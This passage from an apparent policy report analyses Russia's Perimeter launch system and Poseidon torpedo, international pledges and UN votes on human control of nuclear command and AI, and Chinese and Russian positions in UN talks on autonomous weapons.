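In the early 1990s, the American analyst John Hines interviewed many Soviet insiders, who disagreed about whether the system could launch without a human crew. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, described a system whose sensors would trigger a launch automatically once the leadership had activated it in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, who had worked at a missile research institute, recalled that he and his colleagues had designed a fully automatic version but that the General Staff had rejected it.

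Yarynich also said the Soviet Union had considered a system without people and rejected it. Blair's account included a crew, and Pavel Podvig, a physicist who studies Russia's nuclear forces, also does not think Perimeter launches by itself. Yarynich's evidence deserves the most weight because he worked on the system and explained it in detail. But he described the Soviet version, and outsiders do not know what Russia has changed since.

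Part of the disagreement may be about words. Once the crew has fired the command rockets, everything that follows can happen without human help, so an officer thinking of transmission could honestly call the system automatic. The nickname "Dead Hand" adds to the confusion, because some writers use it for the rejected design and others for Perimeter.

The crew has limited control over a launch. Its members can refuse to launch, and Yarynich thought they might. He told Hoffman that a young officer who felt the ground shaking might see no sense in destroying the other half of the world, and that he himself would not launch in that officer's place. But the crew cannot see what has happened outside, and it cannot telephone anyone to ask, because it receives the decision only if the lines are dead.

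### The argument that Perimeter buys time

Yarynich saw Perimeter as a safeguard against hasty decisions. Missiles from an American submarine might reach Moscow in 10 to 15 minutes. A leader who expects to die in the attack, and thinks no one could retaliate afterward, has a strong reason to launch as soon as the warning arrives. If he trusts Perimeter, he can switch it on and wait. If the warning was false, no bombs explode and he switches it off.

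To illustrate how valuable waiting could be, suppose, with invented numbers, that a false alarm convincing enough to reach the president occurs once in 20 years and a real surprise attack once in 1,000 years. False alarms would then outnumber real attacks by 50 to 1, so any given warning would have only about a 2 per cent chance of being real. A president who always launched on warning would almost certainly start a nuclear war by mistake before ever answering a real attack. A real attack is more likely during a crisis, so the odds would be less lopsided then, but waiting could still prevent a catastrophe.

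This argument also explains why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. A secret system cannot deter an enemy, a point made in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, but it can still calm the leaders who know about it.

It is much less clear that Perimeter has this effect in Russia today. Podvig has argued that the Soviet Union intended to wait for actual explosions before retaliating, which fits Yarynich's account. But in October 2018 President Putin described a strategy of retaliating once Russia's early-warning system confirmed that missiles were on their way. The next month Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, said that Perimeter still worked and that Russia had even improved it. He added that few missiles might be left for it to launch after an American first strike. A leader who believes this still has a reason to launch early, even if the command rockets are reliable.

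### How one explosion could meet two conditions

The opposing argument is that Perimeter could turn a single false or misleading signal into an attack with every surviving missile. A launch order ordinarily passes through several people, any of whom might doubt it, as Petrov doubted a missile warning, but with Perimeter almost no one outside the bunker could object.

Requiring several conditions at once is supposed to prevent a mistaken launch. Suppose the leaders switch the system on during a month-long crisis. Over that month, the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting a nuclear attack, and the links to the General Staff have a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the two faults are unrelated, the chance that both occur is 1 in 100,000.

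But signs of a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the General Staff may well be related. A nuclear accident near Moscow, or a terrorist's nuclear bomb in the city, would produce light, tremors, pressure and radioactivity, and could also cut the lines to the General Staff. The sensors would correctly detect a nuclear explosion, but the crew could wrongly conclude that the United States had attacked. Because one event could meet both conditions, it would be a mistake to multiply their separate probabilities. Even the preliminary authorisation may not be independent, since a false satellite warning could be why the leaders switched the system on.

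Perimeter thus helps prevent a launch in response to a false warning like the one in 1983, but it adds to the danger if a single bomb does explode. Which effect matters more depends on how often each situation arises. False warnings have been fairly common, whereas no stray nuclear bomb has ever destroyed a capital's communications. This makes the argument for waiting somewhat stronger, provided that leaders actually wait and the crew remains free to refuse.

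Russia has not disclosed whether it uses AI in Perimeter. The Soviet version followed fixed rules, so it was not AI under RSIS's definition, which covers only systems trained on large datasets. A trained system might better distinguish one explosion from a full attack, but it would have no data from a real nuclear war to learn from, and the crew would find its errors harder to understand.

### Poseidon

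Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to an enemy's coast. Putin announced it in March 2018 and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it with its reactor running. Presumably a person would choose the target and order the launch. The difficulty for human control comes after launch, when the torpedo crosses the ocean without a crew.

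Russia has not explained whether its commanders could stop the Poseidon torpedo after launch, when it would probably be out of radio contact. A ballistic missile cannot be called back, but it arrives within about half an hour. At 100 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would need just over four days to travel 10,000 kilometres, so the two sides could agree to a ceasefire while it was still on its way. If commanders could not stop it, Poseidon would lack the "timely intervention" that Russia lists among its measures of human control. As a munition, however, it falls outside Russia's definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

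### Russia's nuclear policy of 2024

On 19 November 2024 Putin approved a new version of Russia's nuclear deterrence policy, under which the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The policy does not mention AI or Perimeter. Because the president may be dead when the crew launches the rockets, Perimeter is compatible with the policy only if his preliminary authorisation counts as the decision.

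The policy also lists circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons, including when it has "reliable" information that an enemy has launched ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies. The 2024 version added reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross Russia's border. The policy does not specify who or what judges the information to be reliable. Hundreds of drones approaching at different heights would produce far more data than a few missiles, and an army might want AI to process it. A president could then keep the sole right to order a nuclear strike while depending on software to detect an attack.

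Russian officials have been more willing to mention Perimeter as a threat than to discuss regulating it. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded President Trump of the system, using its nickname "Dead Hand", during a quarrel on social media. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia.

Russia explained its views on AI more fully that October, when it told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee why it would oppose a resolution on AI in nuclear command. According to the machine-made record in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), the Russian delegate called such initiatives "clearly premature". He argued that states had no shared understanding of AI or of human control, so any commitments would be speculative and open to different interpretations. He also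 wanted the subject discussed mainly among nuclear-armed states and as part of wider talks on strategic stability.

The complaint about definitions resembles Russia's position on conventional weapons. But in 2021 Russia committed to human control of lethal autonomous weapons, even though states had not agreed on how to define those either. It could make a similarly general commitment on nuclear launch. Perhaps it considers nuclear command too sensitive, or wants to keep its rivals unsure about Perimeter. The delegate's statement is not evidence that Russia wants a machine to make the launch decision.

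### The pledges of 2022 and 2024

The other four nuclear powers recognised by the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) have all made public commitments on human control. In a joint paper for the treaty's 2022 review conference, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that their countries should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

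The 2022 pledge is broader than the Biden–Xi statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge also covers "informing" that decision, which includes warning of an attack, and "executing" it, which includes transmitting the order. If an AI system wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch three minutes later, the launch would satisfy the Biden–Xi wording. The 2022 pledge would also require people to have played some part in producing the report, though it leaves open whether briefly checking a screen would be enough.

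Perimeter would probably satisfy the Biden–Xi wording as well, since leaders switch it on and a crew decides whether to launch. It is harder to reconcile with the 2022 pledge, because the crew relies on sensors for information and the missiles can launch without anyone at their silos. These are only comparisons, since Russia has joined neither text.

The narrow wording of the 2024 statement was fairly easy for China to accept. In keeping with its no-first-use pledge, China planned for decades to survive an attack before retaliating, so it had little need for instant decisions. The Pentagon says China is now building the ability to launch on warning. If so, the warning stage, which the statement does not cover, will matter much more to China than before.

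Neither text provides for verification. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. States could agree, for example, that software must never be the only evidence of an attack, or that two officers must examine the original satellite data before anyone wakes the president. Other governments could not easily verify such rules, but military staffs could train to follow them.

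### The UN vote on AI in nuclear command

Russia and the United States voted against Mexico's resolution in committee, where it passed by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States as the opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

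The UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they contain AI, so it applies to a system like Perimeter even if Perimeter still follows fixed rules. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons.

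| Text | Warning | Decision | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | Human control and involvement in critical actions | Human control | Human control and involvement in critical actions |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Not covered | Human control | Not covered |
| Russia's deterrence policy, 2024 | "Reliable" information, with no rule on who judges it | The president decides | No rule on automation |
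| UN resolution, 2025 | Human control and oversight | Human control, and no decisions initiated by AI | Human control and oversight |

The votes do not reliably show what governments think about human control. Britain and France voted against a resolution that approvingly quotes their own commitment to human control. RSIS reports that they and the United States objected because the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command. That is a rather weak reason to oppose a demand for human control, and they may also have disliked letting states without nuclear weapons set expectations for those that have them.

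RSIS describes China's reasons for abstaining as similar. The resolution quotes the Biden–Xi statement but goes well beyond the decision to launch and calls for published policies, so China was not rejecting its own promise by abstaining. At the same committee meeting, China objected to language on nuclear transparency in a resolution proposed by Japan. A dislike of transparency may also have contributed to its abstention on Mexico's text, though this is an inference.

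Russia's vote against the resolution was thus not unusual for a nuclear power, but Russia is the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT from which the resolution quotes no commitment. The resolution urges other states to make similar declarations, and Russia could do so without accepting the rest of the text.

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, but it is unclear whether states voted on it again that year. The 2026 review conference of the NPT failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). On 4 December the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. China, Russia and the other seven nuclear-armed states boycotted their meeting, according to Lederer's *UN conference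 warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026).

### The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026

Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed on a short declaration. China and Russia released it, according to *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and limits on the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement Reagan and Gorbachev adopted in 1985. They add that their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

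The declaration does not mention AI or human control. This is a little surprising, because Trump and Xi met separately that day and, according to the American account, agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. The three governments may have left the subject out because Russia objected, or because nobody proposed it for such a brief text.

The dialogue could still take it up, since a false warning is one of the most obvious nuclear risks. The format would also suit Russia's stated preferences, because all the participants have nuclear weapons and could discuss AI together with other strategic stability issues. If Russia refuses to discuss human control there too, its objection to the UN resolution was probably about more than the choice of forum.

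## Do China and Russia form a bloc?

China and Russia are both major military powers that value their veto in Geneva, but these similarities do not by themselves make them a bloc. They would be a bloc in the full sense if they held the same position, voted the same way and coordinated their actions. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee the others, because governments can vote alike without consulting each other, and close partners can agree to differ in public.

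China and Russia disagree about whether autonomous weapons need new law. Russia has voted against every UN resolution on these weapons since 2023, and China has voted against none. The two governments consult each other about military AI, but there is little sign that they act together in the talks.

### New rules or existing rules

In the opening debate of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, China favoured "setting up new rules" for emerging technologies, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia said that the answer to problems with conventional weapons "lies purely in full compliance" with the CCW, its protocols and humanitarian law. It also complained that some countries and campaigners use humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to demand prohibitions.

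China and Russia already differed in this way in April 2018, when China called for a ban on use and Russia ruled out negotiating any new law at the same session. In July 2022, Russia's proposal was the only one before the GGE that did not combine prohibitions with other rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions*.

For now, the Chinese and Russian positions have the same effect. China's ban would cover hardly any weapons and must wait until conditions are "ripe", so neither state is offering to give up anything its army wants. The difference still matters to negotiators. China accepts that states may prohibit some autonomous weapons, so other governments can bargain with it over which ones, for instance by asking it to drop "evolution" from its list of conditions. Russia rejects prohibitions altogether, which leaves nothing similar to bargain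 over.

### What they have in common

China and Russia both want to keep discussion of autonomous weapons in the CCW. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls it "the most appropriate forum". Russia went further in September 2026, calling it "the best possible platform" and describing discussion elsewhere as "counterproductive", according to the United Nations transcript of the debate.

But the United States, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea all praised the CCW in similar terms at the same meeting. South Africa did too, and it warned against moving the talks elsewhere even though it wanted a clear mandate to negotiate. A preference for the CCW therefore doesn't distinguish China and Russia from their rivals, or even from supporters of a treaty.

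China and Russia both favor decisions by consensus, which gives each of them a veto. The United States and India have the same veto, and China can use its own to block Russian proposals as well as American ones.

China and Russia are most alike in their suspicion of standards written by Western governments. China complains of rules made by "certain country blocs", and Russia of standards that constrain "undesirable" countries but not the governments that wrote them. When Ambassador Li Song presented China's position paper on military AI in December 2021, he said that China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported. He presumably had the United States in mind, but he also wanted great powers to show restraint in developing AI weapons, which would apply to Russia too. Russia prefers to talk about the benefits of these weapons, and in September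 2026 it again saw "big advantages" in them.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has considered a resolution on LAWS every autumn since 2023. The resolution goes first to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and gives every member state a vote. The table shows the committee's votes.

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | China | Russia | United States |
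|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Abstained | Against | For |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Did not vote against | Against | Did not vote against |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Did not vote against | Against | Against |

The full Assembly later adopted the first two resolutions by similar margins, 152 to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, reports that in 2025 China abstained and the United States and Russia voted against.

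The 2026 figures come from *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold follows the talks for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group for international law. He lists the five opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States but does not name the nine states that abstained, so China may have abstained again, stayed away or voted in favour. A vote in favour would be a notable change from 2025.

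How much the votes reveal depends on what each resolution requested. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and in 2024 it arranged consultations in New York. A government could oppose both because it wanted the subject to stay in Geneva. That does not explain Russia's vote against the 2026 resolution, which called on the CCW, Russia's own preferred forum, to "advance to negotiations on an instrument".

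The 2025 resolution also built on the GGE's work and urged states to complete it. Weeks earlier, Russia had told the First Committee that it welcomed "the meaningful work" of the GGE, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia evidently likes the GGE as a place for discussion, but not what most other states want it to produce.

Political scientists often count an abstention as halfway between yes and no. On that scale, China was half a step from Russia in both 2023 and 2025. The United States was a full step from Russia in 2023 but voted the same way as Russia in 2025. Averaged over the two years, China and the United States were equally far from Russia.

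China can abstain on a text in New York without stopping it, but Geneva works by consensus, so a government with doubts there must either object or let the text through. If China took the same position in Geneva as it did when it abstained in New York in 2023 and 2025, it would not block a mandate to negotiate. However, the New York resolutions are not binding, and a government may be more cautious about a decision that leads to a treaty.

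### The September 2026 report

The GGE met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 before adopting its final report. The Chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to the preparatory meeting and described agreed elements on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, how existing law applies, human control and judgement, reducing risks, and accountability. In the report, the group asks the Review Conference to endorse these elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and to decide by consensus how the group should continue, but it does not recommend negotiations.

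Austria complained that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. According to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), the Washington Post identified two of them as the United States and Russia, reporting that their representatives had removed several safeguards from the draft. The newspaper cited documents it had reviewed and three people familiar with the talks.

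France listed subjects that the report leaves for later, including legal reviews of modified weapons, technical standards for testing, and limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. Those limits were the part of the draft closest to China's worry about weapons that evolve beyond human expectations. China still welcomed the report and thanked the Chair for his "tremendous effort".

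Austria accepted the same omissions because the alternative was probably no report at all, so China's acceptance of them does not show that it was helping Russia. But China's welcome of the report suggests that it would not risk consensus for a limit on self-modifying weapons.

The wording that survived also suits Russia, which has long denied that control requires operating a weapon directly. It allows people to exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", as Italy noted with approval. The same wording suits other armies that rely on limits set before launch.

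### The dispute over observers

Russia's behaviour before the Review Conference had little to do with autonomous weapons. Russia wanted to restrict when observers could speak, and its main target was the European Union. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that the EU has attended as an observer since 1995 and has used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

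Russia had also done this in November 2024, when it refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting unless observers accepted restrictions, so the parties met informally (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society*, 2024). According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, Russia wanted each non-governmental body to speak only once, after states had finished the whole agenda, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner".

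At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia let observers speak on condition that they made no accusations against states, and warned that its agreement to the rules would be "null and void" if they did. No other delegation spoke in support before the chair confirmed the rules, and China's opening statement did not mention observers.

On 12 and 13 November, two annual CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war ended without adopting an agenda. Russia now wanted observers confined to one segment at the end of the day. If any state complained that a speaker was being political, the whole segment would have to stop. Ireland, speaking for the EU's presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also objected to Russia's conditions.

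Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked adoption of the agenda on 16 November, the opening day of the Review Conference. Delegations reached the topic of autonomous weapons later that week. The dispute shows that Russia is willing to block proceedings alone, but it is poor evidence of Russia's views on the weapons, since Russia had just obstructed meetings on mines in the same way.

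### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The main proposal before the conference came from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee on autonomous weapons. On 23 October he suggested 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted to move faster, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027.

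A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. Jurist reports that by the middle of the conference, campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the text.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
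| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
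| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported on Friday evening that Russia was among the states stalling and that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. By then, supporters of a treaty had conceded a lot to win over Russia and the United States. At 2:00 they were no longer asking for a commitment to binding rules. Løvold reports that Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both terms were dropped.

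The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Some delegates suspected the familiar tactic of claiming to lack authority in order to extract concessions, but he may have been telling the truth. These accounts of closed meetings are second-hand, and Løvold's employer favours a treaty, but they are consistent with Russia's public position. In September, Russia had said that it wanted the GGE to "remain a forum for discussions".

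The change of verb probably matters less than the other losses. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution that created a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty in 2024, so the verb evidently does not prevent states from producing a treaty if they want one. But the 2019 resolution specified a convention, whereas the Geneva mandate specifies only "an instrument", and no longer one that contains prohibitions. The GGE is to work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. Russia can object again at that point, as can any other party.

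The new mandate is still a small advance on the previous one. Since 2023 the GGE had worked on "a set of elements of an instrument", and it must now produce the instrument. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed it as an achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

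### China's part in November

Løvold, ABC News and Jurist blame Russia and the United States for the weak result, and none of them mentions China. This is some evidence that China was not a leading opponent, since reporters would have had good reason to name a third great power. It does not show that China supported a protocol, because a delegation can disagree quietly in a closed meeting or say nothing when another is already objecting.

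China's earlier statements do not make its preference clear. In September it said it hoped that the conference would reach a "mutually acceptable mandate" through "consensus-based negotiations". It meant negotiations about the mandate, and almost any outcome that Russia and the United States accepted would fit this wording. A text with "prohibitions and restrictions" would have matched China's own plan to prohibit unacceptable weapons and regulate acceptable ones. But China was not among the seven states that proposed a quick start to negotiations.

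The most likely explanation is that China benefits from Russia's objections without having to share them. While Russia blocks negotiations, China can support a binding instrument in principle without having to decide which weapons it should cover. This would be free-riding, which requires no agreement between the two governments. Other states will learn how serious China is about a binding instrument only if Russia stops objecting, or if China has to respond to a draft with broader prohibitions than China itself proposes.

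Human Rights Watch (2021) described a similar division of roles five years earlier. It named Russia, the United States, India and Israel, but again not China, as primarily responsible for the previous Review Conference's failure to agree on a path to new law.

### Consultations and joint statements

Chinese and Russian diplomats held consultations on military AI in Beijing in early 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry said afterwards that the two countries' approaches were close and that they should cooperate further, above all in the GGE. When Putin visited Beijing that May, he and Xi agreed in a joint statement to consult regularly on AI and to coordinate their positions on its regulation in international forums.

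These texts are the best evidence for calling the two states a bloc, because they state an intention to coordinate and the Russian account of the consultations mentions the group that discusses autonomous weapons. But they do not show that the two states have a common policy. The May statement deals with AI regulation in general, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. Russia also had a reason to stress how close the two approaches were, since it was usually more isolated than China. In November 2024, for example, Russia voted against the resolution on LAWS and China did not.

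China and Russia have given the GGE separate papers on autonomous weapons, in which China recommends a legal prohibition and Russia recommends no new instrument. They have coordinated more closely on weapons in outer space. In 2008 they jointly proposed a treaty against placing weapons there, and in 2014 they presented a revised draft. Diplomats from both countries defended the same text against the same objections. The seven states that wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2027 also shared one proposal and one timetable.

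They also voted differently in 2025 on a resolution about AI in nuclear command, which Russia opposed while China abstained. Xi and Putin did not announce a shared position on autonomous weapons in the Shenzhen declaration, which they issued with Trump while delegates in Geneva were arguing over the mandate.

The differences between the Chinese and Russian positions more plausibly reflect separate interests than coordination. The positions already differed in 2018, and each country has its own reasons for its position. Russia is fighting a war in which it uses and tests these weapons. China wants to appear as a supporter of international law, particularly to developing countries, many of which want a treaty. Votes and statements alone can't rule out coordination, because they would look much the same if Russia were blocking so that China could look moderate.

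### Russia and the United States

Russia's position is now closer to that of the United States than to China's on whether to start negotiating binding rules, the question that divided the Review Conference. Russia and the United States both voted against the resolutions of 2025 and 2026, and both have preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines to negotiations on a protocol. If the Washington Post's sources are right, both also weakened the GGE's report. Løvold concludes that both got what they wanted from the conference, a process that commits them to nothing and preserves their vetoes.

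The United States and Russia have different reasons. The United States has promoted voluntary norms for military AI, including a political declaration on responsible use launched in 2023. Russia rejects the idea of "responsible" use and thinks existing law needs no additions. The United States can therefore welcome a detailed non-binding instrument, while Russia has reason to oppose even that.

In its statement of September 2026, the United States praised the GGE's paragraphs on control and human judgement and wanted more work on how the law applies and on when states should review modified weapons. It suggested a mandate of several years with more sessions each year, subgroups for legal and technical problems, and voluntary exchanges about how states carry out their obligations. Some of this might be a polite way to delay, but it is more specific than Russia's programme, which amounted to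 a new mandate for discussion and no new restrictions.

The United States and Russia also disagree about which weapons the talks cover. The United States counts loitering munitions as lethal autonomous weapons, but Russia's definition excludes them. Løvold attributes the objections that remained in the final hours of the conference to Russia alone. The United States may have been ready to accept the 2:00 text, or content to let Russia refuse it.

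Russia and the United States are not a bloc either. Two delegations can strike out the same paragraph for different reasons and without coordinating, and the Americans openly opposed Russia over the rights of observers. Their agreement in the votes is also recent. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution under President Biden and against those of 2025 and 2026 under President Trump, so another administration could change its vote again. Russia has voted no each time, and in November 2024, before the American change, only Belarus and North Korea joined it.
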